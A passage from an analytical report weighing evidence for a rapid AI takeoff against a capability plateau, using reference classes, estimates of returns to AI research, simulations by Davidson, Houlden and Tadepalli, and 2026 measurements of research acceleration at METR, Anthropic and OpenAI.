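| Productivity growth speeds up | An average of 1.3% a year from 1949 to 2014, on a slight downward trend | Negative |
| Capital receives a rising share of income | A rise of about half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital goods get cheaper ever faster, relative to wages | A fall of 1.5% a year in the 1990s and 0.5% from 2000 to 2012 | Negative |
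| Capital per unit of output rises rapidly | A slow decline | Negative |
| Information technology makes up a growing share of capital | Intellectual property, including software, rose from 2.8% in 1960 to 6.4% in 2012 | Positive |
| Wage growth speeds up | 2.0% a year in the 1990s and 1.1% from 2000 to 2013 | Negative |

Even if the two positive trends continued, they would not bring a singularity for about a century or more. Nordhaus also estimated that including the value of free internet services, which official statistics may miss, would add only about 0.04% a year to productivity growth.

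These results are evidence against the idea that ordinary computers had started an economic explosion by 2014. They barely help distinguish takeoff from plateau, because an economy heading for either one could have produced the same statistics decades earlier. The likelihood ratio between the two is therefore close to 1. The tests would also miss an acceleration confined to AI software, at least until it affected wages and prices elsewhere.

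### S-curves and the position of the ceiling

The history of individual technologies looks more favourable to a plateau, since many have followed an S-shaped curve. Airliners, for example, cruise at about the same speed as in the 1960s.

A field can keep advancing after one of its technologies levels off. Engineers built computers from vacuum tubes, then separate transistors, then integrated circuits, and the cost of a calculation kept falling throughout. Nordhaus notes that when chip speeds seemed to slow in the early twenty-first century, machines working in parallel and better software made up for it in many applications. So the forecast depends on whether we compare AI with a component, such as the vacuum tube, or with computing in general. Even if today's neural networks are only a component, finding a replacement might take a long time.

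S-curves also give little reason to expect a ceiling near the human level. In the nineteenth century, employers paid well for "lightning calculators", people who could add several columns of figures at once. Calculating machines overtook them and then improved by many orders of magnitude. Cranes and cars likewise went far beyond human strength and speed. None of these machines learned its skill from human examples, however, so their history can't show whether human training data will hold AI back.

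### A method for building a prior from reference classes

A reference class is a group of past cases that resemble the one in question. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, demonstrates a method for deriving a probability from several such classes. The report is about when human-level AI would arrive, so its results can't serve as a prior for whether takeoff or a plateau would follow. Its method can still show how much a prior depends on the choice of reference class.

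Davidson starts with Laplace's rule of succession, which treats each year of research as a trial with a constant but unknown chance of success. The rule applies indifference to that chance by making every value from 0 to 1 equally likely at first. After n failures, the probability that the next trial succeeds is 1/(n + 2). With 64 failed years since AI research began in 1956, the rule gives a 1/66 chance of success in the next year and a 20% chance by 2036.

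Davidson rejects this result because it relies on a 50% chance of success in the first year of research. It also implies a 91% chance of success within ten years. That figure rises to 99% if a trial lasts a month instead of a year, so the estimate again depends on the choice of partition.

The solution is to choose a more sensible probability for the first year. If that probability is 1/N, the simplest version of the method gives a probability of 1/(N + n) after n failures. Davidson used four reference classes to constrain N. The last column of the table shows what each value implies.

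| Reference class | Probability of success in the first year | Human-level AI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field tries to build | At least 1/3,000; conservatively 1/300; optimistically 1/50 | At least 0.5%; 4%; 12% |
| Transformative technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | At most 1/100, or 1/300 on a stricter view | At most 9%, or 4% |
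| Developments that transformed work and society | At most 1/130 | At most 8% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | About 6% |

The widest range is within the class Davidson considered most informative, where the highest value is more than 20 times the lowest. Davidson's central estimate also varied with the definition of a trial. It was 4% when counting years, 8% when counting researchers' work and 15% when counting computing power. After weighting the different versions, Davidson settled on about 8%, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%, and called the choice of inputs highly subjective.

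Davidson's second class served partly as a check on the method. If scientists are pursuing ten transformative technologies and the method gives each a high probability, it predicts too many breakthroughs. We can apply a similar check to takeoff. Engineers have used chips to design better chips for decades, and programmers use compilers to build compilers. A forecaster who gave every such feedback loop a 50% chance of runaway improvement would have expected many takeoffs that never happened. These are imperfect precedents for fully automated research, though, because people still did essential work in every case.

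### How far history favours either hypothesis

The same method gives a rough idea of what history implies about takeoff and a plateau. Suppose a forecaster considers only two classes: research across the whole economy, where r is about 0.3, and research on chips, where r is about 5. If AI research resembles economy-wide research, the forecaster gives takeoff a 15% chance and a plateau 30%, counting a near-standstill as a plateau. If it resembles chip research, the probabilities are 75% and 5%. These numbers are illustrative, but the overall forecast depends on how much weight the forecaster gives each class.

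| Weight on the economy and on chips | Rapid takeoff | Capability plateau |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 27% | 25% |
| 50% and 50% | 45% | 18% |
| 20% and 80% | 63% | 10% |

The top row comes close to equal weight, so someone could reach roughly equal weights in good faith from historical evidence. The split is still far from fifty-fifty, because at least 48% of the probability belongs to trajectories that are neither a takeoff nor a plateau. The row also depends on a firm view that improving AI is much more like improving the whole economy than like improving chips. That view is hard to defend, because AI software has more in common with other computing technologies than with farming or retail, and Epoch AI's estimates for software, including computer chess, are well above 0.32.

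History favours takeoff over a plateau near the human level, but only weakly. Growth has accelerated when technology enlarged the workforce that improved it, and none of the reference classes here shows a ceiling close to human ability. But no past acceleration turned years of progress into months, and if AI research had the same returns as research across the economy, a takeoff could fizzle out quickly. Odds of about two to one in favour of takeoff are reasonable, though good measurements of the returns to AI research itself could easily outweigh this evidence.

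## Measured returns to AI research

Historical comparisons put the returns ratio, r, at about 0.3 for research across the whole economy and about 5 for computer chips. AI research could resemble either, so several researchers have tried to measure its returns directly.

### How researchers estimate r

The quickest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research input. Suppose the computing power that an AI system needs for a given result halves every 9 months, while the number of researchers doubles every 18 months. Efficiency then doubles twice for each doubling of input, so r is 2. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) recommends this method only for rough calculations. It works best when efficiency and research input have both grown exponentially, and it can mislead when extra researchers mostly duplicate one another's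 work. Better statistical methods need many measurements of efficiency over time, but for most fields of software only an average growth rate is available.

Computer chess is an exception. Developers have updated the open-source chess engine Stockfish frequently since 2013, and they estimate how much playing strength each update adds. Erdil and colleagues converted those gains into computing power, treating about 99 Elo points as equal to one doubling. They measured research input by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes. Epoch AI reports an r of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. If the errors are normally distributed, there is about a 13% chance that the true value is above 1.

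The same team made estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and two kinds of mathematical software. For each, it had only one growth rate for efficiency and used the number of people publishing relevant papers as the input. All four median estimates are above 1, but none is significantly above it. The computer vision estimate also concerns the computing power needed to train a system, whereas the number of AI researchers a developer can run depends on the computing power needed to use one. Epoch AI reasonably gives more weight to chess because its data are the best, but chess engines are further from modern AI research than computer vision is.

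Tadepalli lists the main published estimates alongside a new one. The published ones include work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, and by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, who wrote the Forethought simulation.

| Estimate | What became more efficient | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | The Stockfish chess engine | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
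| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several kinds of software | None given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | AI software after full automation | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Tadepalli | AI systems at a fixed level of performance | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central estimates are slightly above 1, but only the range for language models is entirely above 1. The six estimates are not all independent, because Davidson and Houlden started from a computer vision estimate in which efficiency doubles every 9 months, and Tadepalli averaged the same growth rate with three others. The 95% confidence interval for that doubling time is 4 to 25 months, and an error in it would affect both results.

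### What counts as research input

Ho and Whitfill distrust their own figures. For language models, they measured research input by the number of published papers on language processing, which misses work in other fields that language models draw on. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses residual connections, a technique that owes much to computer vision research. Counting the staff of AI companies has a similar flaw, because those companies also use ideas from universities.

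These omissions probably make r look too low. If outside research has grown more slowly than research inside the companies, total input has doubled fewer times than company input, so each doubling of the total has produced more progress. Erdil and colleagues note that the choice of input measure matters most in new fields, where a narrow measure grows very fast because it starts near zero.

Tadepalli reports figures that show how much r, the measure of returns to AI research, depends on what counts as research input. The central estimate has AI efficiency growing about 2.5-fold a year. Staff at the leading developers has grown about 2.4-fold a year, which gives an r of 1.07. If research input also includes the computing power used for experiments, it has grown about 3.2-fold a year, and r falls to 0.80. But research and engineering staff across the whole sector has grown by only about 23%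 a year, which would make r about 4.4. The same progress in AI can therefore imply a feedback loop that slows down, if r is below 1, or one that accelerates very quickly, if r is far above 1.

Efficiency is no easier to measure. Tadepalli's four estimates of its growth range from 9% a year to more than threefold a year. The lowest comes from researchers who retrained older AI designs with and without specific innovations. They found that most of the gains between 2012 and 2023 depended on model size, and the rest amounted to only a factor of 2.6 over the whole period. Dividing the lowest and highest rates by staff growth at leading developers gives values of r from 0.1 to 1.4.

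Even a long record may not show that the chosen input caused the progress. The estimate of 0.32 for the US economy, for example, uses 67 yearly figures from 1948 to 2014. Research input and productivity rose almost in parallel over that period, so the figures contain about as much information for separating the effects of λ and β as three independent ones would. Erdil and colleagues couldn't reject, at the 5% level, the hypothesis that the measured input had no effect on productivity. Someone who already believes that research drives productivity can still use the 0.32, but the data give that belief little support.

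Jones's equation also may not apply to a software intelligence explosion. Economists designed it for economies in which research input grows by a few percent a year. A software intelligence explosion would raise that input by orders of magnitude within a few years, so even a perfect estimate of r from past data might not hold.

### Can more researchers replace computing power?

Past AI research had growing amounts of computing power for experiments, while a software intelligence explosion would have a fixed amount. If labour and computing power each account for a fixed share of research effort, r must be multiplied by labour's share to predict acceleration. Ho and Whitfill estimate that labour accounts for about one third of research spending and computing power for the rest. This lowers their figure from 1.89 to 0.63 for language models and from 1.26 to 0.42 for computer vision. Even the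 top of the range for language models falls from 3.21 to 1.07.

Whether this correction is too harsh or too mild depends on how easily researchers can make up for missing experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which a developer increases computing power per researcher when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing. If the elasticity is above 1, researchers and computing power can replace each other fairly easily, but if it is below 1, a shortage of one eventually limits what the other can achieve.

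The main specification gives an elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers of 2.58, which means that a tenfold fall in the relative price of computing would raise computing power per researcher about 380-fold. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, and developers responded by using vastly more of it per researcher. If developers are this flexible, a huge AI workforce could keep making progress with the chips it has, perhaps by designing experiments more carefully or running smaller ones.

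The other specification gives −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from 0, which would mean researchers can't replace experiments at all. Here the input is the number of experiments a developer can run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models grew so quickly that the cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. Developers still kept paying for the experiments rather than switching to more researchers. The results conflict because spending on the input increases in both specifications, but its price falls in one and rises in the other.

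Whitfill and Wu see advantages in each specification. The main one has better data, but if it were right, accounting for the size of training runs should have left the elasticity unchanged, and it fell from 2.58 to about 0. For the frontier-experiment version, Whitfill and Wu had no records of how much computing power developers used for research, so they assumed that it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of frontier-sized experiments constant, and they acknowledge that it could make their estimate badly wrong. It may even explain most of the result, because it makes research computing rise in step with training computing regardless of prices.

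The main result also depends on how the price of computing is calculated. When Whitfill and Wu calculated it differently, the elasticity fell to 0.89, on the other side of the threshold. Neither specification is strong enough to settle whether limited computing power would stop an intelligence explosion.

A bottleneck could also be fairly loose. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson considers a formula equivalent to an elasticity of about 0.83. Even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then make software progress only about 30 times as fast, but that would still allow a rapid takeoff.

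One commenter objected that the ratio of researchers to computing power has already changed by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard bottleneck. Davidson found this persuasive against the simple formula, but less so if progress depends on the number of experiments at near-frontier size. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) describes evidence from a University of Chicago research group that the algorithmic improvements that help large models most are the ones that take the most computing power to find and validate. This supports the case for a tighter bottleneck, although future AI systems might be better than people at predicting from small experiments what will work in large ones.

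### Experiments that would narrow the range

Ho and Whitfill conclude that further analysis of the same records will achieve little and that researchers should run experiments. One such experiment would train models with different combinations of algorithms and training data to separate the gains from improving each. If better data account for most of the progress, AI systems that only invent algorithms could contribute less, though AI might also produce or select better data.

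Another experiment would randomly assign researchers different computing budgets and compare each group's progress. Developers normally give the largest budgets to the projects they consider most promising, so without random assignment, budget and success would be correlated even if computing power made no difference. Whitfill and Wu also plan randomised trials to estimate the elasticity of substitution.

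Researchers could also test whether improvements found in small training runs still work in much larger ones. If they usually do, a fixed stock of chips can support many useful experiments. Testing this at the largest scale requires a frontier training run, which very few organisations can afford. Ho and Whitfill don't expect experiments to resolve the dispute completely, because the growth models that use the experimental results could still be wrong.

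### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

Without good measurements, forecasters can specify a range for each uncertain quantity and run a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each quantity and calculates the result. Davidson and Houlden's simulation for Forethought starts when a developer can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, and it holds computing power fixed from then on.

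The simulation draws r from a log-uniform distribution between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. Davidson and Houlden reached that median by adjusting the computer vision estimate of 1.4. They doubled it to 2.8 because better training makes AI more capable as well as cheaper, and raised it to 4 to include improvements made after the main training run. They then lowered it to 3 because computing power for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers would no longer have new scales of hardware to exploit, and to 1.2 because AI would have used up some of the easier ideas before full automation.

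Each step is plausible, but together they leave a lot to judgement. Accepting only the upward adjustments gives 4, while accepting only the downward ones, in the same proportions, gives about 0.4. Reasonable people could start from the same figure and reach conclusions about that far apart.

The second input is the initial speed-up. Davidson and Houlden assume that automation immediately makes software progress 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8, again on a logarithmic scale. In a survey, five AI researchers' answers implied a typical speed-up of 10 when they estimated the total directly and 28 when they estimated its sources separately. A simple growth model gives 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median because less capable AI systems would already have made some of the easy gains.

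The third input is the distance to the limits of software, which they sample uniformly between 6 and 16 years of progress at the recent pace. They estimate that AI at this stage would need 100 to a million times as much computation to train as a person uses in a lifetime of learning, and that learning could become 10,000 to 10 billion times more efficient than human learning. They acknowledge a fair amount of guesswork here. As software approaches its limit in the simulation, r falls steadily to 0. A fourth, less important input determines how much researchers get in one another's way.

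Progress initially accelerates in about 60% of cases, though this figure depends on using a logarithmic scale for r. The next table gives the results for compressed progress. Its last column is a simple calculation of what would happen if the pace stayed constant after the initial speed-up and software had no limit.

| Progress at the recent pace | Time taken | Share of simulations | Share at a constant pace |
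|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 1 year or less | 57% | 60% |
| At least 10 years | 1 year or less | 18% | 17% |
| At least 3 years | 4 months or less | 41% | 21% |
| At least 10 years | 4 months or less | 12% | 0% |

The simulation attributes half of recent AI progress to software and half to growth in computing power. If computing power stays fixed, software must therefore improve at six times its recent pace to produce three years of progress in one year. A log-uniform distribution from 2 to 32 gives a 60% chance that the initial speed-up is at least sixfold, close to the simulation's 57%. Over a year, the cases in which progress accelerates and those in which it slows roughly cancel out.

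So the simulation's best-known result depends more on the initial speed-up than on r, and the evidence for that speed-up includes the opinions of only five researchers. The value of r matters much more for the four-month results. There, acceleration roughly doubles the chance of three years' progress and accounts for the entire chance of ten years' progress.

The results also change with the starting point. In a variant where AI takes over research gradually, the chance of three years' progress in one year is 59%, but the chance of ten years' progress rises from 18% to 32%. Davidson and Houlden raised both r and the distance to the limits in that variant because it starts at an earlier stage of AI development. They describe their model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact figures.

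This simulation can't produce a capability plateau near the human level, because even the nearest limit leaves room for six more years of progress, equivalent to a millionfold increase in effective computing power. Davidson and Houlden list this as a limitation of the model, since current methods might stop producing gains soon after AI takes over the research.

### Tadepalli's two conditions

Tadepalli examines whether recent trends are fast enough to produce a software intelligence explosion before AI has automated every research task. The model separates two kinds of progress that a single r combines. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much work AI does on those tasks per unit of computing power. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough.

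Greater efficiency alone can't keep speeding up research, because the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. Under Tadepalli's central assumptions, if AI could do half of the tasks, even unlimited AI labour would make research only about 6 times as productive as it would be with people alone. If AI could do 90% of them, the maximum would be about 370 times. Near that maximum, making AI cheaper to run achieves almost nothing until it can do more of the tasks.

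Greater capability alone fails for a different reason. If a developer's chips can run the equivalent of 100 human researchers, teaching the AI to do more tasks doesn't add researchers; the same 100 have to cover more work. Total research labour stays at the human staff plus 100, while new ideas keep getting harder to find.

The two conditions are that each of these ratios exceeds 1:

efficiency returns = growth of efficiency ÷ growth of research labour

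capability returns = rate at which the human-only share of tasks shrinks ÷ ((1 − σ) × growth of research labour)

Here σ measures how easily extra work on one research task can make up for too little on another. If σ is low, the tasks humans still do limit progress more, so AI has to take them over faster.

Nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks that records which ones AI can do, so Tadepalli estimates the shrinking human share from METR's time horizon, the task length at which AI succeeds half the time. The calculation multiplies the growth of the time horizon by the share of that growth due to software, and then by a number describing how work is spread across tasks of different lengths. At that number's central value, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work.

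The simulation draws values for six inputs 200,000 times. The last column shows how much of the uncertainty about an explosion would disappear if researchers knew that input's exact value.

| Input | Central value | Range | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of efficiency | 2.5-fold a year | 1.5- to 7.5-fold | 45% |
| Growth of research labour | 2.4-fold a year | 1.9- to 3.2-fold | 11% |
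| Growth of the time horizon | 6.9-fold a year | 4.8- to 10.6-fold | 0% |
| Software's share of that growth | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 | 1% |
| Spread of work over task lengths | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 | 2% |
| Substitution between tasks, σ | 0.61 | 0–0.83 | 2% |

Efficiency returns have a median of 1.07 and exceed 1 in 56% of the draws. Capability returns have a median of 2.01 and exceed 1 in 85%. Both exceed 1 in 49% of the draws, only capability returns do in 37%, only efficiency returns do in 7%, and neither does in the remaining 7%.

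Efficiency is therefore the more likely obstacle, and its growth rate matters far more than any other input. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The other five inputs together account for only 24% of the uncertainty, and the rest comes from the way the inputs combine. Even if capability returns were certain to exceed 1, the share of draws with an explosion would rise only from 49% to at most 56%.

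### Why 49% is not a probability

Tadepalli warns that 49% is the share of draws that end in an explosion, not the probability of one. The draws come from ranges that Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence, and other reasonable choices would give a different share.

Efficiency returns depend heavily on how the underlying growth estimates are weighted. The central growth rate for efficiency is an average of four estimates, in which the one based on the falling cost of running AI counts for half and the others for a sixth each. If all four counted equally, median efficiency returns would fall from 1.07 to 0.92. If Tadepalli had left out the very low estimate from the retrained designs and divided its weight between the other two training-based estimates, the median would have risen to about 1.24. With the same spread of values around the median, efficiency returns would exceed 1 in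 about 43% of draws with equal weights and 68% without the low estimate, even though neither change adds any new fact about AI.

Some of the data are also thin. The estimate of how work is spread over task lengths uses 96 tasks that people completed under timed conditions, but it is determined by the tasks that took longer than four hours, and there were only 15 of those. The efficiency and research labour figures also cover different periods, with the cost of running AI measured from April 2024 to November 2025 and staff growth measured since late 2022.

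Tadepalli's model also leaves out computing power for experiments, which is the constraint Whitfill and Wu tried to measure. If experiments are a serious bottleneck, 49% is too high. But the model could understate the acceleration if AI systems choose research directions better than any person could, because it counts this only as doing an existing task more efficiently.

In the model, some human work always remains, however advanced AI becomes. Its results therefore don't directly apply to what would happen after AI matches people at the whole job of AI research, the point where the takeoff and plateau hypotheses begin. Tadepalli says that case would require a different model.

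### Even odds from measurement and from ignorance

Davidson and Houlden find acceleration in about 60% of cases, and Tadepalli finds it in 49%. Although these figures are close to 50%, they differ in basis and meaning from a fifty-fifty prior derived from the principle of indifference.

Tadepalli's result gives a reason for even odds that, unlike ignorance, also indicates what evidence would change them and by how much. With research labour growing 2.4-fold a year, efficiency returns exceed 1 only if efficiency also grows by more than 2.4-fold a year. An explosion would look very unlikely if better measurements put the true rate at 1.5-fold, and likely if they put it at 5-fold, subject to the limits on experiments that the model omits. A forecaster who starts near even odds for this reason should expect to move a long way from them once someone measures efficiency growth more accurately.

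The simulations also compare futures with and without acceleration, rather than takeoff with a plateau. In the 51% of Tadepalli's draws without an explosion, AI keeps improving at a percentage rate that eventually falls, but it never reaches a ceiling. Treating that 51% as the probability of a plateau would count every future in which progress merely slows as a plateau. It would also overlook takeoffs that come from a large initial speed-up without lasting acceleration.

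A forecaster who accepts Davidson and Houlden's 57% probability of three years of progress in one year still has to estimate separately how likely a nearby ceiling is. Under the earlier example's assumptions about ceilings, the probability of takeoff would be about 51% and the probability of a plateau 20%.

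## What AI developers and evaluators observed in 2026

Most of the data behind the estimates of r come from years when people did nearly all AI research. By late 2026, AI systems were doing a substantial share of it at the leading developers, so people could observe part of the feedback loop directly. Besides a takeoff or a plateau, what they saw could be explained by a one-time speed-up, in which AI assistance or a new training method raises the pace once and leaves it there. The early stages of such a speed-up could look just like the start of a takeoff.

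### Longer tasks

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI system's time horizon as the length of task it completes successfully half the time, where length is the time human experts need. METR estimates this by fitting a curve that relates the system's chance of success to task length. The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons now double about every 3.6 months and that public models reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

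Doubling every 3.6 months means growing tenfold in a year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by the METR researcher Cotra (2026), gives a doubling rate for 2019 through 2025 that works out to less than fourfold growth a year. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. A model reached about 12 hours within weeks, and by March Cotra thought the forecast was much too conservative. But in November METR reported 27 hours on different tasks, which is only slightly above the forecast.

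The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The 12-hour estimate had a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. A longer test would need much more skilled work, since having two people attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours.

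Doubling the time a task takes humans also raises its difficulty for AI more at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Extending the AI time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes early progress look more impressive than it was, but it can't explain the growth since March 2025, when the best horizon was already above 30 minutes.

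Takeoff and plateau both assume that AI reaches human level at AI research, so both imply that horizons will lengthen until then. The faster growth would be surprising if a ceiling were already slowing progress. A one-time speed-up explains it as well as a takeoff does. Tenfold growth is near the top of the range in Tadepalli's simulation, where slow growth in efficiency was the more likely obstacle to an explosion.

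### The pace of progress at Anthropic

METR has also examined the speed of research from inside the AI developer Anthropic, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes. Over eleven weeks from August to October 2026, METR staff working there held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests.

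On that index, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the index give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to the tests than its competitors' models. METR judges overall that progress on well-specified tasks is roughly twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

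The result surprised some well-informed people. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year. Even so, a doubling is far short of a rapid takeoff.

Outsiders can check only part of METR's case. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz infers that METR has a stronger argument than the one it could publish. But METR cautions that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so seeing it might not settle the matter.

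### Computing power, staff or AI?

A feedback loop requires AI itself to be causing the faster progress. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It attributes the rest to other factors, such as hiring and new methods that people discovered, which it thinks probably mattered more in late 2025.

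If computing power did not speed up, software progress must have sped up by more than overall progress did. If software contributed half of recent progress, as in Davidson and Houlden's simulation, software progress must triple for overall progress to double, because 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. Counting only the 80% of the acceleration that came from AI, software progress would be 2.6 times as fast instead of 3. Using the all-developer figure of 1.4 for overall progress, it would be 1.8 times as fast, before any adjustment for AI's share.

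AI may therefore have reached the bottom of the simulation's range of 2 to 32 times for the initial speed-up while people still direct the research. This makes a large initial speed-up, and so a rapid takeoff, more plausible.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats the findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. Davidson divides the feedback loop into three steps and considers each separately:

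- **Better models supply more research labour.** Davidson now thinks this step is much stronger than before, because about two years' worth of progress on the index appears to have added far more labour than expected.
- **More labour increases total research effort.** The evidence here has changed less. Progress sped up without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the most extreme view of bottlenecks, in which extra labour barely helps. It doesn't count against a limit at several times today's pace.
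- **More effort produces better models.** Davidson considers this step a little stronger, because part of the speed-up seems to have come from progress becoming easier.

Davidson adds that people who doubt AI's contribution should instead raise their estimate of the third step, unless hiring or computing power for experiments also sped up. Something must have produced the progress. But this supports a lasting feedback loop only if the higher returns persist. A new training method could produce a burst of improvement and then stop yielding gains.

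The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist gives roughly that sceptical explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that began in 2024. OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. AI agents were too weak at the time to explain the change. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount only in late 2025, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reasoning models later. If so, each company has sped up once, rather than the whole industry speeding up twice.

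Epoch AI found partial support for this view. In its analysis, progress accelerated on three of four capability measures, beginning with the shift to reasoning models. Those three mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically.

Mowshowitz accepts that the scores of public models alone would fit a single jump with the arrival of Mythos, Anthropic's largest new model, and no change in the underlying pace. Scores from Anthropic's unreleased models don't fit that account. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) finds that a jump followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace fits well.

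Later data could distinguish between these explanations. If a new training method caused the change, the pace should hold steady or fall as the method's benefits run out. If AI research is driving progress, the pace should keep rising as the models improve. One year of scores is not enough to tell, because METR's interval is consistent with both a pace that rose from 1.7 to 2.3 times the old one and a pace that stayed at 2 times.

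### The fall in pretraining loss

Pretraining is the first stage of training a language model, in which it learns to predict text. Its loss, which developers often express as log-perplexity, measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and proposed the measure as a common basis for safety standards.

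*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed the 13 OpenAI models in this record, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Their loss, measured as log-perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to the resources used to train it, would suggest a slowdown, because each equal reduction in loss requires a larger multiple of computing power than the last.

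The sevenfold figure is so high largely because the period before it was unusually slow. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), log-perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. The fall from 0.99 to 0.76 averages roughly 0.06 a year over about four years, and the recent rate is two to three times that.

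gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, gives a simple explanation for the stall and the recovery. OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Once it had solved the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated research, done by people, and use computing power that had been available all along. gw doesn't claim that this is certainly true, but considers it the explanation that any other has to beat. On this account, much of the acceleration would end once OpenAI had caught up.

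The measurement is also open to question. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. OpenAI has changed how its models divide text into units, which can affect the score, and acknowledges that the test sample is small. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, released Anthropic's own loss curve but noted that loss does not capture gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining.

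OpenAI's loss broke from its earlier trend, but two indexes of general capability did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a December 2026 research note in which METR tentatively attributes this discrepancy to differences in how much models gain from producing more text before they answer. A sudden improvement in prediction therefore doesn't have to produce an equally sudden improvement in capability.

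The record weakens the argument that a long flat stretch in pretraining loss is evidence of a plateau. In late 2025, someone who saw almost three years of flat loss could have concluded that pretraining had reached its limit, and would have been proved wrong within months. Extrapolating from the steep part of 2026 could be just as misleading, because the break in the curve is at least as likely under a one-time speed-up as under a takeoff.

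### Uneven performance at research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reports internal tests of its agents on real research work. It estimates that in October the agents completed, without help, 46% of assigned tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

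These tasks are more realistic than those in a standard test, but researchers chose which ones to delegate, and their choices may have changed. The rise from 23% to 46% understates the improvement if growing trust led them to delegate harder tasks, and overstates it if they learned which tasks suit an agent.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal results from OpenAI and Google with extrapolations from METR's time horizons. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizon is 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly than the extrapolations from June to October. The comparison shows how risky it is to infer performance in an actual laboratory from performance on a test, but because it uses extrapolated values, it doesn't show that METR's measured horizons are wrong by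 the same factor.

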